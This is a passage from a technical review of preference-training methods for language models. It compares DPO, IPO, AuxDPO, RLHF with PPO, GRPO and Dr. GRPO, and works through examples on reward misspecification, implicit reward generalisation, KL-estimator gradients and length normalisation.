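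In training, the pessimistic version becomes a forward KL penalty added to the loss. Hu and colleagues' alternative to DPO includes the same penalty, and Jiang and colleagues get a similar effect by continuing to train on the reference model's fine-tuning data. Unlike RLHF's reverse KL, the forward KL requires only samples from the reference model, so it is easy to estimate without generating text during training. The table compares the methods on the opening example, with a single comparison won by B, β = 1, and a reward model that scores B one point higher than A.

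| Quantity to minimise | Policy 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Policy 0.02, 0.06, 0.92 | Policy 0.175, 0.525, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| IPO loss | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Distillation loss on the pair A, B | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Chi-squared preference optimization loss | 0.054 | 0.195 | 0.065 |
| Penalty on the pair's total, λ = 1 | 0.018 | 4.705 | 0 |
| Forward KL | 0.191 | 1.345 | 0.163 |

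Adding the forward KL to DPO, IPO or distillation fixes C's probability at exactly 0.3 in this example, whatever the penalty's weight. C then has an implicit reward of zero, which amounts to assuming that its true reward equals β log Z(x), the soft average for the prompt. The comparison provides no evidence for or against that assumption.

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts, using one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They built training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the comparisons. The stand-in preferred the longer summary in 61% of the original pairs, so the sets in which short summaries usually won were misleading. Every distillation method beat DPO and IPO on the sets in which the longer summary won half the time or less. An ensemble of five reward models with different length biases generally did best on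 those sets. DPO with only the forward KL penalty showed no advantage over the distillation methods, which suggests that the reward model's scores mattered more than the penalty.

The gains were smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers had not introduced a bias. The ensemble method beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. When the two methods were compared directly, the ensemble won 49.7% of the time and DPO won 46.9%.

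## What does DPO learn when the network cannot represent the true reward?

DPO's derivation assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. A real network cannot set each response's probability independently, so it can express only some implicit rewards. If none of these matches the true reward up to an offset for each prompt, the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the labellers' preferences.

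Gopalan and colleagues work out what DPO learns in that case. If labellers compare a pair n times and prefer the first response with probability p, while the implicit rewards predict a probability of q, the expected loss on the pair is

n × (H(p) + d(p||q)).

Here H(p) is the entropy of the labellers' choice, and d(p||q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the KL divergence between two biased coins. Training cannot change H(p), so DPO minimises the sum of n d(p||q) over all pairs. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection. DPO picks the reward closest to the true reward among those the network can express, with each pair's contribution to the distance weighted by how often labellers compared it.

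When the network cannot represent the true reward, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, so what DPO learns depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset. If the network could represent the true reward, the divergence d(p||q) would reach zero for every pair, and these counts wouldn't matter.

### Three responses and one parameter

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to

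e^θ, e^−θ and 1.

The reference model is the policy at θ = 0, which gives each response a probability of one third. The implicit rewards of A, B and C are βθ, −βθ and 0, apart from a shared offset. C's implicit reward is therefore always halfway between those of A and B, whereas in the true reward A is halfway between B and C. The table shows the value of u = βθ that would fit each pair on its own.

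| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | Best u for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | 2u | −0.5 |
| B minus C | 2 | −u | −2 |
| A minus C | 1 | u | 1 |

A negative u makes B the most likely response, which is correct. But labellers also prefer A to C, and this policy can raise the probability of A relative to C only by lowering the probability of B.

Gopalan and colleagues used 50 comparisons of A with C and five of each of the other two pairs. With β = 1, the loss is lowest at u = 0.40. The implicit rewards then predict that labellers prefer A to C 60% of the time and B to A 31% of the time, but the true rate is 73% in both cases. The policy produces A 47% of the time, C 32% and B, the best response, 21%. Its average true reward is 1.90, compared with 2 for the untrained reference model.

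The calculation uses the exact Bradley–Terry preference rates, as if the data were unlimited, and finds the exact minimum of the loss, so neither noise nor poor optimisation explains the result. The reference model covers all three responses equally, which shows that broad coverage does not guarantee a good policy once the network is restricted. The result is worse than likelihood displacement because here the worse response A gains probability while the better response B loses it.

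The failure requires lopsided data, because A ends up above B only if comparisons of A with C outnumber those of each other pair by more than about 3.65 to 1. With ten comparisons of each pair, u is −0.43, the policy favours B, and the average reward rises to 2.17. If the reference model had written the pairs itself, as in the DPO paper's outline, it would have produced all three pairs equally often. Developers who reuse comparisons between other models' responses have no guarantee of this balance.

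### What RLHF does with the same policy

In two-stage RLHF, a separate reward model that can express the true reward fits all three pairs exactly, whatever their counts. Maximising the penalised objective then gives a θ whose average reward is at least as high as the reference model's, because θ = 0 is always available and has no penalty.

| Policy, with β = 1 | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
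| Reference model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| RLHF, true reward | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |
| RLHF, unrestricted policy | | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 2.58 |

RLHF with the one-parameter policy still makes A less likely than C, because a single parameter can't do better, but it gets the best response right.

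For large β, where the policy stays near the reference model, Gopalan and colleagues derive an approximate solution:

θ ≈ θ₀ + F⁻¹g/β.

Here θ₀ is the reference model's parameter, g is the gradient of the average reward at θ₀, and F is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the policy's probabilities change with its parameters. This is a natural gradient step, a standard update in reinforcement learning. In the example, g is −1/3 and F is 2/3, so θ is about −0.5/β.

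DPO with equal counts came close to that value, at −0.43. This is because d(p||q) is roughly proportional to the squared error in the gap when reward gaps are small, and the least-squares fit to the three gaps is exactly −0.5. The same algebra holds for other policies if the reference model generates the pairs. A restricted network therefore makes the results of DPO and RLHF differ mainly when the pairs come from another source or the reward gaps are large.

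RLHF's advantage also depends on the reward model. If the reward model could represent only rewards of the form u, −u and 0, it would learn u = 0.40 from the lopsided data, and RLHF would produce the same bad policy as DPO. Shi and colleagues prove general results of this kind for exact optimisation with unlimited data.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimum | Which method does better |
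|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Either, but a tie if both can express the same rewards |

When only the policy is too weak, DPO can still do worse than RLHF even if it collects new pairs from the policy during training. But if the reward model is also too weak in the same way, collecting new pairs can make DPO do better than RLHF.

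Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by training GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, to give harmless answers, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was weakened, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was. When both were weakened, RLHF did worse than online DPO, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being too weak. They give the same explanation for DPO beating PPO in the original DPO paper, where the reward model started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs.

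A policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to fail to represent the true reward. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to set the probability of the first word according to how well the response is likely to continue. In Shi and colleagues' sparse-reward example, only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks like (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks like d/n. The faster rate requires an estimator designed to find sparse rewards, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't use.

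### AuxDPO's extra variables

For a restricted policy, reward changes other than offsets can also be harmless, or nearly so. In the three-response example, when θ increases slightly from zero, A gains exactly as much probability as B loses. Adding the same number to the rewards of A and B, but not C, therefore leaves the gradient g unchanged.

Gopalan and colleagues' method, AuxDPO, learns such changes alongside the policy. Each response gets an auxiliary variable δ(x,y), and the loss for a pair becomes

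−log σ( (implicit reward gap) + δ(x,y_w) − δ(x,y_l) ).

The variables have to satisfy

Σ ρ(x) π_ref(y|x) δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) = 0,

where the sum covers all prompts and responses and ρ(x) is the frequency of the prompt. Under this condition, using δ as a reward would give no gradient at the reference model.

In the example, the condition reduces to δ(A) = δ(B). If both equal c and δ(C) is zero, the gap between A and C is u + c, which should equal 1, and the gap between B and C is −u + c, which should equal 2. The solution, c = 1.5 and u = −0.5, fits all three pairs exactly, so the pair counts no longer affect the result. The average reward is 2.20 with either dataset. IPO and DPOP, a version of DPO that penalises lowering the preferred response's probability, both failed on the lopsided data, with θ = 0.10 and an average reward of 1.97.

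AuxDPO's solution matches the approximate RLHF optimum, and the proof guarantees a small error only when β is large. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and the exact RLHF optimum is −0.053. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives −0.5 and the exact optimum is −1.0, so AuxDPO moves θ half as far as it should. Developers often set β to 0.1 or less, where the approximation may be poor. But DPO's failure in the example does not depend on a large β. The implicit reward gaps are exactly proportional to θ, so lowering β leaves u at 0.40 and pushes the policy further towards A. At β = 0.1, the policy produces A 98% of the time. This one-parameter example proves that such a reversal is possible, but not that it is common in language models.

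The AuxDPO code for large models also departs from the theorem. The condition on δ contains one equation for each trainable parameter of the network, while a dataset of n pairs has only 2n auxiliary variables. With eight billion equations and far fewer variables, the only exact solution is generally δ = 0, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. The code therefore replaces the condition with a penalty computed on each batch and adds a small term that favours nonzero δ. The language-model experiments test this looser method.

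They show a sizeable improvement. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The model scored 25.4% before preference training.

| Training pairs | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO also ranked responses by probability more accurately than DPO in all 12 tests, which covered three models, two benchmarks, and training on either the benchmark's own pairs or UltraFeedback. For the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs.

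Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as expected if it corrects for limited capacity. But the gains in the table come from training every parameter, and a network of that size should be able to fit nearly all the training pairs. Some of those gains may therefore have another cause, such as the auxiliary variables absorbing noisy labels.

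A larger network can in principle remove this kind of misspecification. But Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger network cannot remove the error that remains when people's preferences fit no scalar reward.

### How well implicit rewards rank new responses

A network that fits its training pairs perfectly may still rank new responses badly. To test this, researchers usually train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same language model on the same comparisons. They then count how often the explicit reward and the policy's implicit reward each rank the preferred response higher in unseen pairs.

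*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) is an early systematic comparison of DPO's implicit reward model with an explicitly trained one, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Lin and colleagues trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the tests on held-out pairs and in over 90% of the tests on other datasets. They report that the implicit model's accuracy dropped by an average of 3% across their five settings, and by 7% at most. In smaller tests with Gemma 2B, the implicit model also did worse when only the prompts or only the source of the responses changed.

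The explicit reward model also gave better results when used for training. Lin and colleagues had Gemma 2B write new responses, labelled them with either the explicit or the implicit reward model, and trained Gemma on them with DPO. After two rounds, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

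Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase UltraFeedback's test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, to change the wording but keep the meaning. They also tested the models on different subjects: maths and code for those trained on UltraFeedback, and general chat and code for those trained on RewardMATH. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

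| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5 | 51.7 |

For RewardMATH, the "new wording" pairs came from a different maths benchmark. The implicit models scored almost perfectly on RewardMATH itself but did little better than guessing on those pairs.

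After training on general chat, the implicit models were ten points better than the explicit ones at judging maths and code, so they don't always generalise worse. This need not contradict Lin and colleagues, whose test sets covered chat, summaries and answers to questions, with none devoted to code or reasoning. The two papers do differ on unseen pairs from the training distribution. Lin and colleagues found no clear winner there, while Razin and colleagues found the explicit models ten points ahead on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues chose their training settings on UltraFeedback, which may have helped their implicit models.

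### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how a training step on one pair changes the reward of some other response. In an explicit model whose hidden representations stay fixed, that change is proportional to

h · (h_w − h_l),

where h, h_w and h_l are the representations of the other response, the preferred response and the rejected one. Representations tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response gains reward too.

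In an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a token a in the other response and a token b in the preferred one, the coefficient is

1[a = b] − P_b(a) − P_a(b) + Σ P_a(v) P_b(v),

where 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, P_a and P_b are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions, and the sum covers the vocabulary.

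For example, if the model would begin either response with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 40% and "No" 10%, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.42. When the preferred response begins with "Yes", the coefficient is 0.42 for another response that begins with "Yes" and −0.48 for one that begins with "Sure". Training on "Yes" therefore tends to lower the reward of "Sure", although the two mean the same, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens must add up to 1.

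In the extreme case where responses are one token long and the hidden representations stay fixed, an implicit reward model provably ranks pairs of tokens that were absent from training with exactly 50% accuracy, however long it trains. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

In an experiment with full training, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were 100% accurate and the implicit ones about 2%. That is far below chance, so training had moved the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

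### Does the implicit model suffer from having to generate?

Other researchers had suggested instead that the implicit reward is inaccurate because DPO has to teach the same model to write good responses as well as judge them. Writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank responses accurately even if the model rarely generates correct ones. The reward can put every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in 10³⁰ attempts, the trained model could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still almost never write a correct one.

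One experiment compared implicit and explicit reward models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit model, built on the one-billion-parameter Pythia-1B, told correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it generated no correct routes.

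This counts against the theory as an explanation of ranking accuracy. Razin and colleagues note that the difficulty of writing good responses may still explain why DPO policies sometimes do worse than RLHF policies. They also ruled out two smaller differences between the reward models as causes of the gap. It persisted when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they trained the explicit model on the representations of every token instead of only the last.

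### Evidence from 2026

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B, a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1. The implicit reward ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.7% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model of the same size. At picking the best of several responses, the implicit reward scored 31.1% and the explicit model 42.1%. Explicit models also did better in the earlier studies, but the training of these two models differed in more than the form of the reward.

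However, accurate ranking does not guarantee a good policy. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) trained models on Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked them as they moved away from the reference model. Under DPO, the implicit reward ranked held-out pairs more and more accurately, but the policy's win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. Under RLHF, the learned reward and the win rate rose together throughout the run. But before DPO's win rate began to fall, it was higher than RLHF's at comparable KL divergence.

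## Do reinforcement-learning implementations optimise the KL-penalised objective they state?

The comparisons between DPO and RLHF in earlier sections mostly assumed that RLHF maximises the average reward minus β KL(π||π_ref). This divergence is an average over every response the policy could write, so real systems can't compute it and instead estimate it from responses sampled during training. Depending on the estimate and where the code uses it, training may apply a different penalty from the one stated, or none.

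### PPO and GRPO

PPO gives each token of a sampled response an advantage, which is roughly the reward minus the value network's prediction. It raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the others. The update multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when it was sampled. The clipping rule usually limits this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2.

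DeepSeek's researchers removed the value network in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which they introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token of response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one response in a group of four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one.

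In RLHF with PPO, the KL penalty is part of the reward, as in the simplified formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, as defined in *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO.

### Two estimates of one divergence

For a response sampled from the policy, the two common estimates of KL(π||π_ref) are

K1 = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

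K3 = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1 + log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

K1 averages to the divergence by definition. K3 does too, because π_ref/π averages to Σ π_ref(y|x) = 1 over the policy's responses. The table shows both estimates for the RLHF optimum in the three-response example, where the rewards are 1, 0 and −1, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1.

| Response | Probability under the policy | K1 | K3 |
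|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.784 | 0.450 | 0.088 |
| B | 0.173 | −0.550 | 0.183 |
| C | 0.042 | −1.550 | 2.160 |
| Average over the policy's responses | | 0.192 | 0.192 |

K3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less than K1. Here its standard deviation is 0.42, compared with 0.53 for K1. K3 is the better choice for monitoring how far the policy has moved, but training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an accurate estimate of a quantity can have an inaccurate gradient.

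### Why an unbiased estimate can give the wrong gradient

When the policy changes, the average of an estimate k changes for two reasons. The value of k for each response changes, and so does the frequency of each response. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

∇(average of k) = (average of ∇k) + (average of k ∇log π(y|x)).

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so code that puts k in the loss computes only the first term. Code that puts k in the reward treats k as a constant and so computes only the second.

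For K1, the first term is the average of ∇log π(y|x), which is zero for the reason given in the discussion of baselines, so K1 in the loss adds noise to the updates but no penalty, whatever the value of β. The second term is therefore the whole gradient, and K1 in the reward is correct.

For K3, the first term is the average of ∇log π(y|x) − (π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x). The first part again averages to zero. In the second part, the policy's probabilities cancel, which leaves

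−Σ π_ref(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇KL(π_ref||π).

This is the gradient of the forward KL, the divergence in the opposite direction. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the effect incidental. Multiplying K3's extra term, π_ref/π − 1, by any number λ still gives an unbiased estimate of KL(π||π_ref). But in the loss, the penalty becomes λ times the forward KL, so it vanishes at λ = 0 and doubles at λ = 2.

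Using K3 in the reward gives the remaining term, the gradient of the reverse KL minus the forward KL. Subtracting this difference as a penalty can reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. At the optimum in the table above, the reverse KL is 0.192 and the forward KL is 0.250, so the penalty is negative, at −0.057. The penalty falls without limit as the probability of C approaches zero. C has become rarer than it was under the reference model, so its K1 is negative, and subtracting it raises C's reward from −1 to 0.55. K3 is positive for C, so subtracting it instead lowers the reward to −3.16, which makes C rarer still.

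The table gives the result of exact optimisation for each of the four configurations.

| Estimate and place | Penalty in effect | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| K1 in the loss | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL | 0.746 | 0.180 | 0.075 |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | No optimum | | |

GRPO uses K3 in the loss, so it needs a different formula for the optimal policy. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is

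π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ(x) − r(x,y)),

where λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example it is 1.67. The usual implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), then shows a gap of 0.91 between A and B and 0.47 between B and C, although both true gaps are 1. The right quantity to read from this policy is −β π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), which equals the reward minus λ(x) and recovers both gaps exactly.

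The distortion grows as β shrinks. In the earlier maths problem, with a binary reward, a 10% success rate and β = 0.1, the reverse-KL optimum succeeds 99.96% of the time and has an implicit reward gap of 1. The forward-KL optimum succeeds 91% of the time, and its log-ratios imply a gap of 0.45.

### Tokens and stale samples

These results treat a response as a single choice. Implementations usually compute K1 or K3 for each token and sum them. The sum still correctly estimates the divergence between whole responses, but a token's penalty in the loss leaves out that token's effect on later ones.

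Suppose the policy begins its answers with "Yes" and "No" as often as the reference model does. After "Yes" it continues as the reference model would, but after "No" it writes something very different. Writing "No" less often would reduce the divergence. A token-by-token loss does not train the policy to do this, because the divergence at the first token is zero. With K1 in the reward, the penalties on later tokens also lower the return for choosing "No", which gives the full gradient.

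When K3 is used in the loss, its expected gradient is a sum of forward-KL gradients for individual tokens. The policy generates the text before each token, whereas the forward KL between whole responses would use text sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the sum isn't part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

Stale samples cause another error. Samples often come from a slightly older policy, π_old, because developers take several gradient steps on one batch or generate text on separate machines that run an older copy. If K1 is in the loss and the code doesn't correct for this, the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the samples is −∇KL(π_old||π) instead of zero, so minimising the loss pushes π away from π_old.

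In principle, one can reweight each sample by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was generated. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that an unbiased correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens up to the current one, while GRPO, like PPO, uses only the current token's ratio. The full product can vary widely over a long response, so using it would remove the bias but add a lot of noise.

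### Experiments with the four configurations

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition maths problems and used a program to check the answers. They tried all four configurations with β between 0.05 and 1, and drew fresh samples for every update.

- K1 in the reward was stable.
- K1 in the loss was unstable at some values of β with Qwen, and at all but one with Llama. Where training was stable with Qwen, the results resembled those without a penalty, as the zero gradient predicts.
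- K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value of β with both models.
- K3 in the loss was stable.

Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations on maths problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not covered. Using K1 in the reward gave better results throughout. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on maths and 19% higher on the sciences than with the other configuration, while Llama's was 16% and 4% higher.

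They also put each estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. For K3, the forward-KL terms from the two places cancel. Training had collapsed with K3 in the reward alone, but it ran without trouble with K3 in both places and performed better than with K3 in the loss alone.

The comparison used the same β for both configurations, but this does not make the penalties equally strong. In the three-response example, the forward-KL optimum has an average reward of 0.671, compared with 0.742 for the reverse-KL optimum at the same β. Raising β reduced accuracy in both configurations in Shah and colleagues' experiments, so K1 in the reward may have been more accurate partly because it constrained the policy less. Consistent with this explanation, policies trained with K3 in the loss had a lower forward KL from the starting model, and those trained with K1 in the reward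 had lower entropy. Shah and colleagues say that neither observation directly explains the difference in accuracy.

Tang and Munos avoided this difficulty by plotting reward against divergence. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths, using K3 in the loss gave a similar curve to using a correct gradient. They suggest that the direction of the divergence matters little while the policy stays close to the reference model, because the forward and reverse KL are then nearly equal. With K1 in the loss, the policy diverged further for the same reward.

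The choice mattered much more when the two models differed greatly. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence alone. Using K3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence. A correct gradient for each token reduced it steadily, and gradients that also accounted for effects on later tokens reduced it faster.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, using stale responses from policies up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable with no KL penalty, with K1 in the loss, or with K3 in the reward. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised it, though neither gives an exact gradient in this setting. A penalty can therefore stabilise training even when it is not the one in the stated objective.

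### Have laboratories corrected the estimate?

DeepSeek has. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report for one of its open models, multiplies K3 by the ratio π/π_old for each token before differentiating. Differentiating this product gives both terms of the gradient, and after some cancellation each sampled token contributes

(π/π_old) log(π/π_ref) ∇log π.

Corrected K3 gives the same gradient as K1 for a single token, so the extra part of K3 no longer has any effect. The report attributes unstable training to the uncorrected version, which gives very large weights to tokens that are now much less likely than under the reference model. If a token's probability has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, uncorrected K3 pushes it back up with a weight of 99β, and corrected K3 with a weight of 4.6β.

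*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) had already suggested this correction for whole responses. DeepSeek applies it token by token, so its claim that the gradient is unbiased holds for each token's divergence but not for the divergence between whole responses.

K2, half the square of the log-ratio, leads to the same gradient. Its gradient in the loss is log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, which is correct for fresh samples. But K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, averaging 0.157 in the example instead of 0.192. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a combination called "k3+", which reports the value of K3 but uses the gradient of K2. The training library verl offers k3+ as an option, according to *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, nano-verl's copy of the verl documentation. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*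 (2025) switched to K2 because the exponential in K3 made training unstable when the method scored whole sequences.

Library defaults have been slower to change. Hugging Face's TRL documentation page, *GRPO Trainer*, still gives the uncorrected K3 as its formula for the divergence. TRL's *Paper Index* lists DeepSeek's correction as a setting users can turn on.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does to the reward

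GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the objective. Vojnovic and Yun derive GRPO's stationary policies, which further training would leave unchanged. They ignore clipping and treat each response as a single choice. They say that GRPO's penalty is essentially KL(π_ref||π). This report, like Shah and colleagues, calls that the forward KL, but Vojnovic and Yun call it the "reverse KL", as do Tang and Munos.

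For large groups, the stationary policy satisfies

π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) = 1 − (r(x,y) − r̄(x)) / (β σ(x)),

where r̄(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of the policy's own responses. Without σ(x), this is the forward-KL optimum from above. With it, the effective weight of the penalty is βσ(x) instead of β. As the policy concentrates on responses with similar rewards, σ(x) falls and the penalty weakens.

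In the three-response example with β = 1, σ settles at about 0.50. The policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.841, 0.115 and 0.043, and the log-ratio gaps are 1.48 and 0.57. Rewards of 10, 0 and −10 would lead to exactly the same policy, because dividing by σ removes the scale. The ratio π_ref/π still has equal gaps between neighbouring responses, so it shows that A's reward is as far above B's as B's is above C's, but not how far. Gaps from different prompts are not comparable, because σ(x) differs between prompts.

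If a prompt has only two possible answers, the size of the reward difference has no effect on GRPO's stationary policy. Suppose the reference model gives each answer 50% of the time, one answer's reward is higher by 0.01, and β = 0.04, TRL's default when Vojnovic and Yun wrote. The RLHF optimum gives the better answer 56% of the time. GRPO's stationary policy gives it 99.96% of the time, and would do the same for a difference of 100. Even if the reference model almost never gave the better answer, the stationary policy would give it at least 99.8% of the time. A real run may stop long before reaching the stationary policy, or may never sample the rare answer.

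At the other extreme, with groups of two, the advantage is 1 for the response with the higher reward and −1 for the other. The policy then learns from how often a response beats another sampled from the same policy, which resembles the win rates in IPO more than a Bradley–Terry reward.

Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the KL estimate and subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation together restore the RLHF form. A small discrepancy remains because the group mean includes each response's own reward, which multiplies all the advantages by 1 − 1/G for groups of size G. With 16 responses, this is equivalent to raising β by 7%. Correcting only the KL estimate isn't enough, because more than one policy can then be stationary with large groups and two possible answers.

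### Dr. GRPO and the division by length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to dividing by the standard deviation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. For a binary reward with success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it multiplies a prompt's advantages by 2 if the model succeeds half the time, by 3.3 if it succeeds 10% of the time, and by 10 if it succeeds 1% of the time. Very hard and very easy prompts therefore count for more than the stated objective implies. Without a KL term, this reweighting would not change the optimum for a policy that could treat every prompt separately, but a real network has to trade prompts off against each other.

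They also object that GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, which divides the response's advantage by its length. If half of the responses to a prompt are correct, the centred rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, and each token has the following weight.

| | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| Wrong response | −0.005 | −0.00125 |

Training favours short correct responses over long correct ones, but long wrong responses over short wrong ones, because dividing by length moves all scores towards zero, as it does in the length-normalised DPO loss. It also changes the effect of the baseline. Subtracting r̄(x) from every reward is harmless, but subtracting r̄(x)/|y| favours longer responses because less is subtracted from them. The policy therefore learns something closer to (r(x,y) − r̄(x))/|y| than to the reward itself.

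*RL in Name Only* (2025) describes the same bias and traces much of it to training on incorrect responses. Implementations had this bias before GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO implementations, including those in TRL and verl, and all of them divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not.

Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), no longer divides by the standard deviation, and it divides by a constant instead of the response length. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. Some of the lengthening that other researchers took as a sign of deeper reasoning may therefore come from dividing by length.

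Other developers have adopted only some of these corrections. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight, but it keeps the standard deviation. This change in weighting raised its AIME 2024 score only from 41 to 42, though the developers also report more stable training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* makes the two changes that Vojnovic and Yun identified, dropping the standard deviation and correcting the KL estimate, but still divides by length.

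### Training without any penalty

Many recent systems set β to zero, so they need no KL estimator. Hugging Face made this the default for GRPO in TRL, citing several studies that found the penalty unnecessary, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists four papers that report better results without it. The stated objective sometimes still includes the KL term. For example, *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, gives a loss with a KL term but lists a KL coefficient of 0.0.

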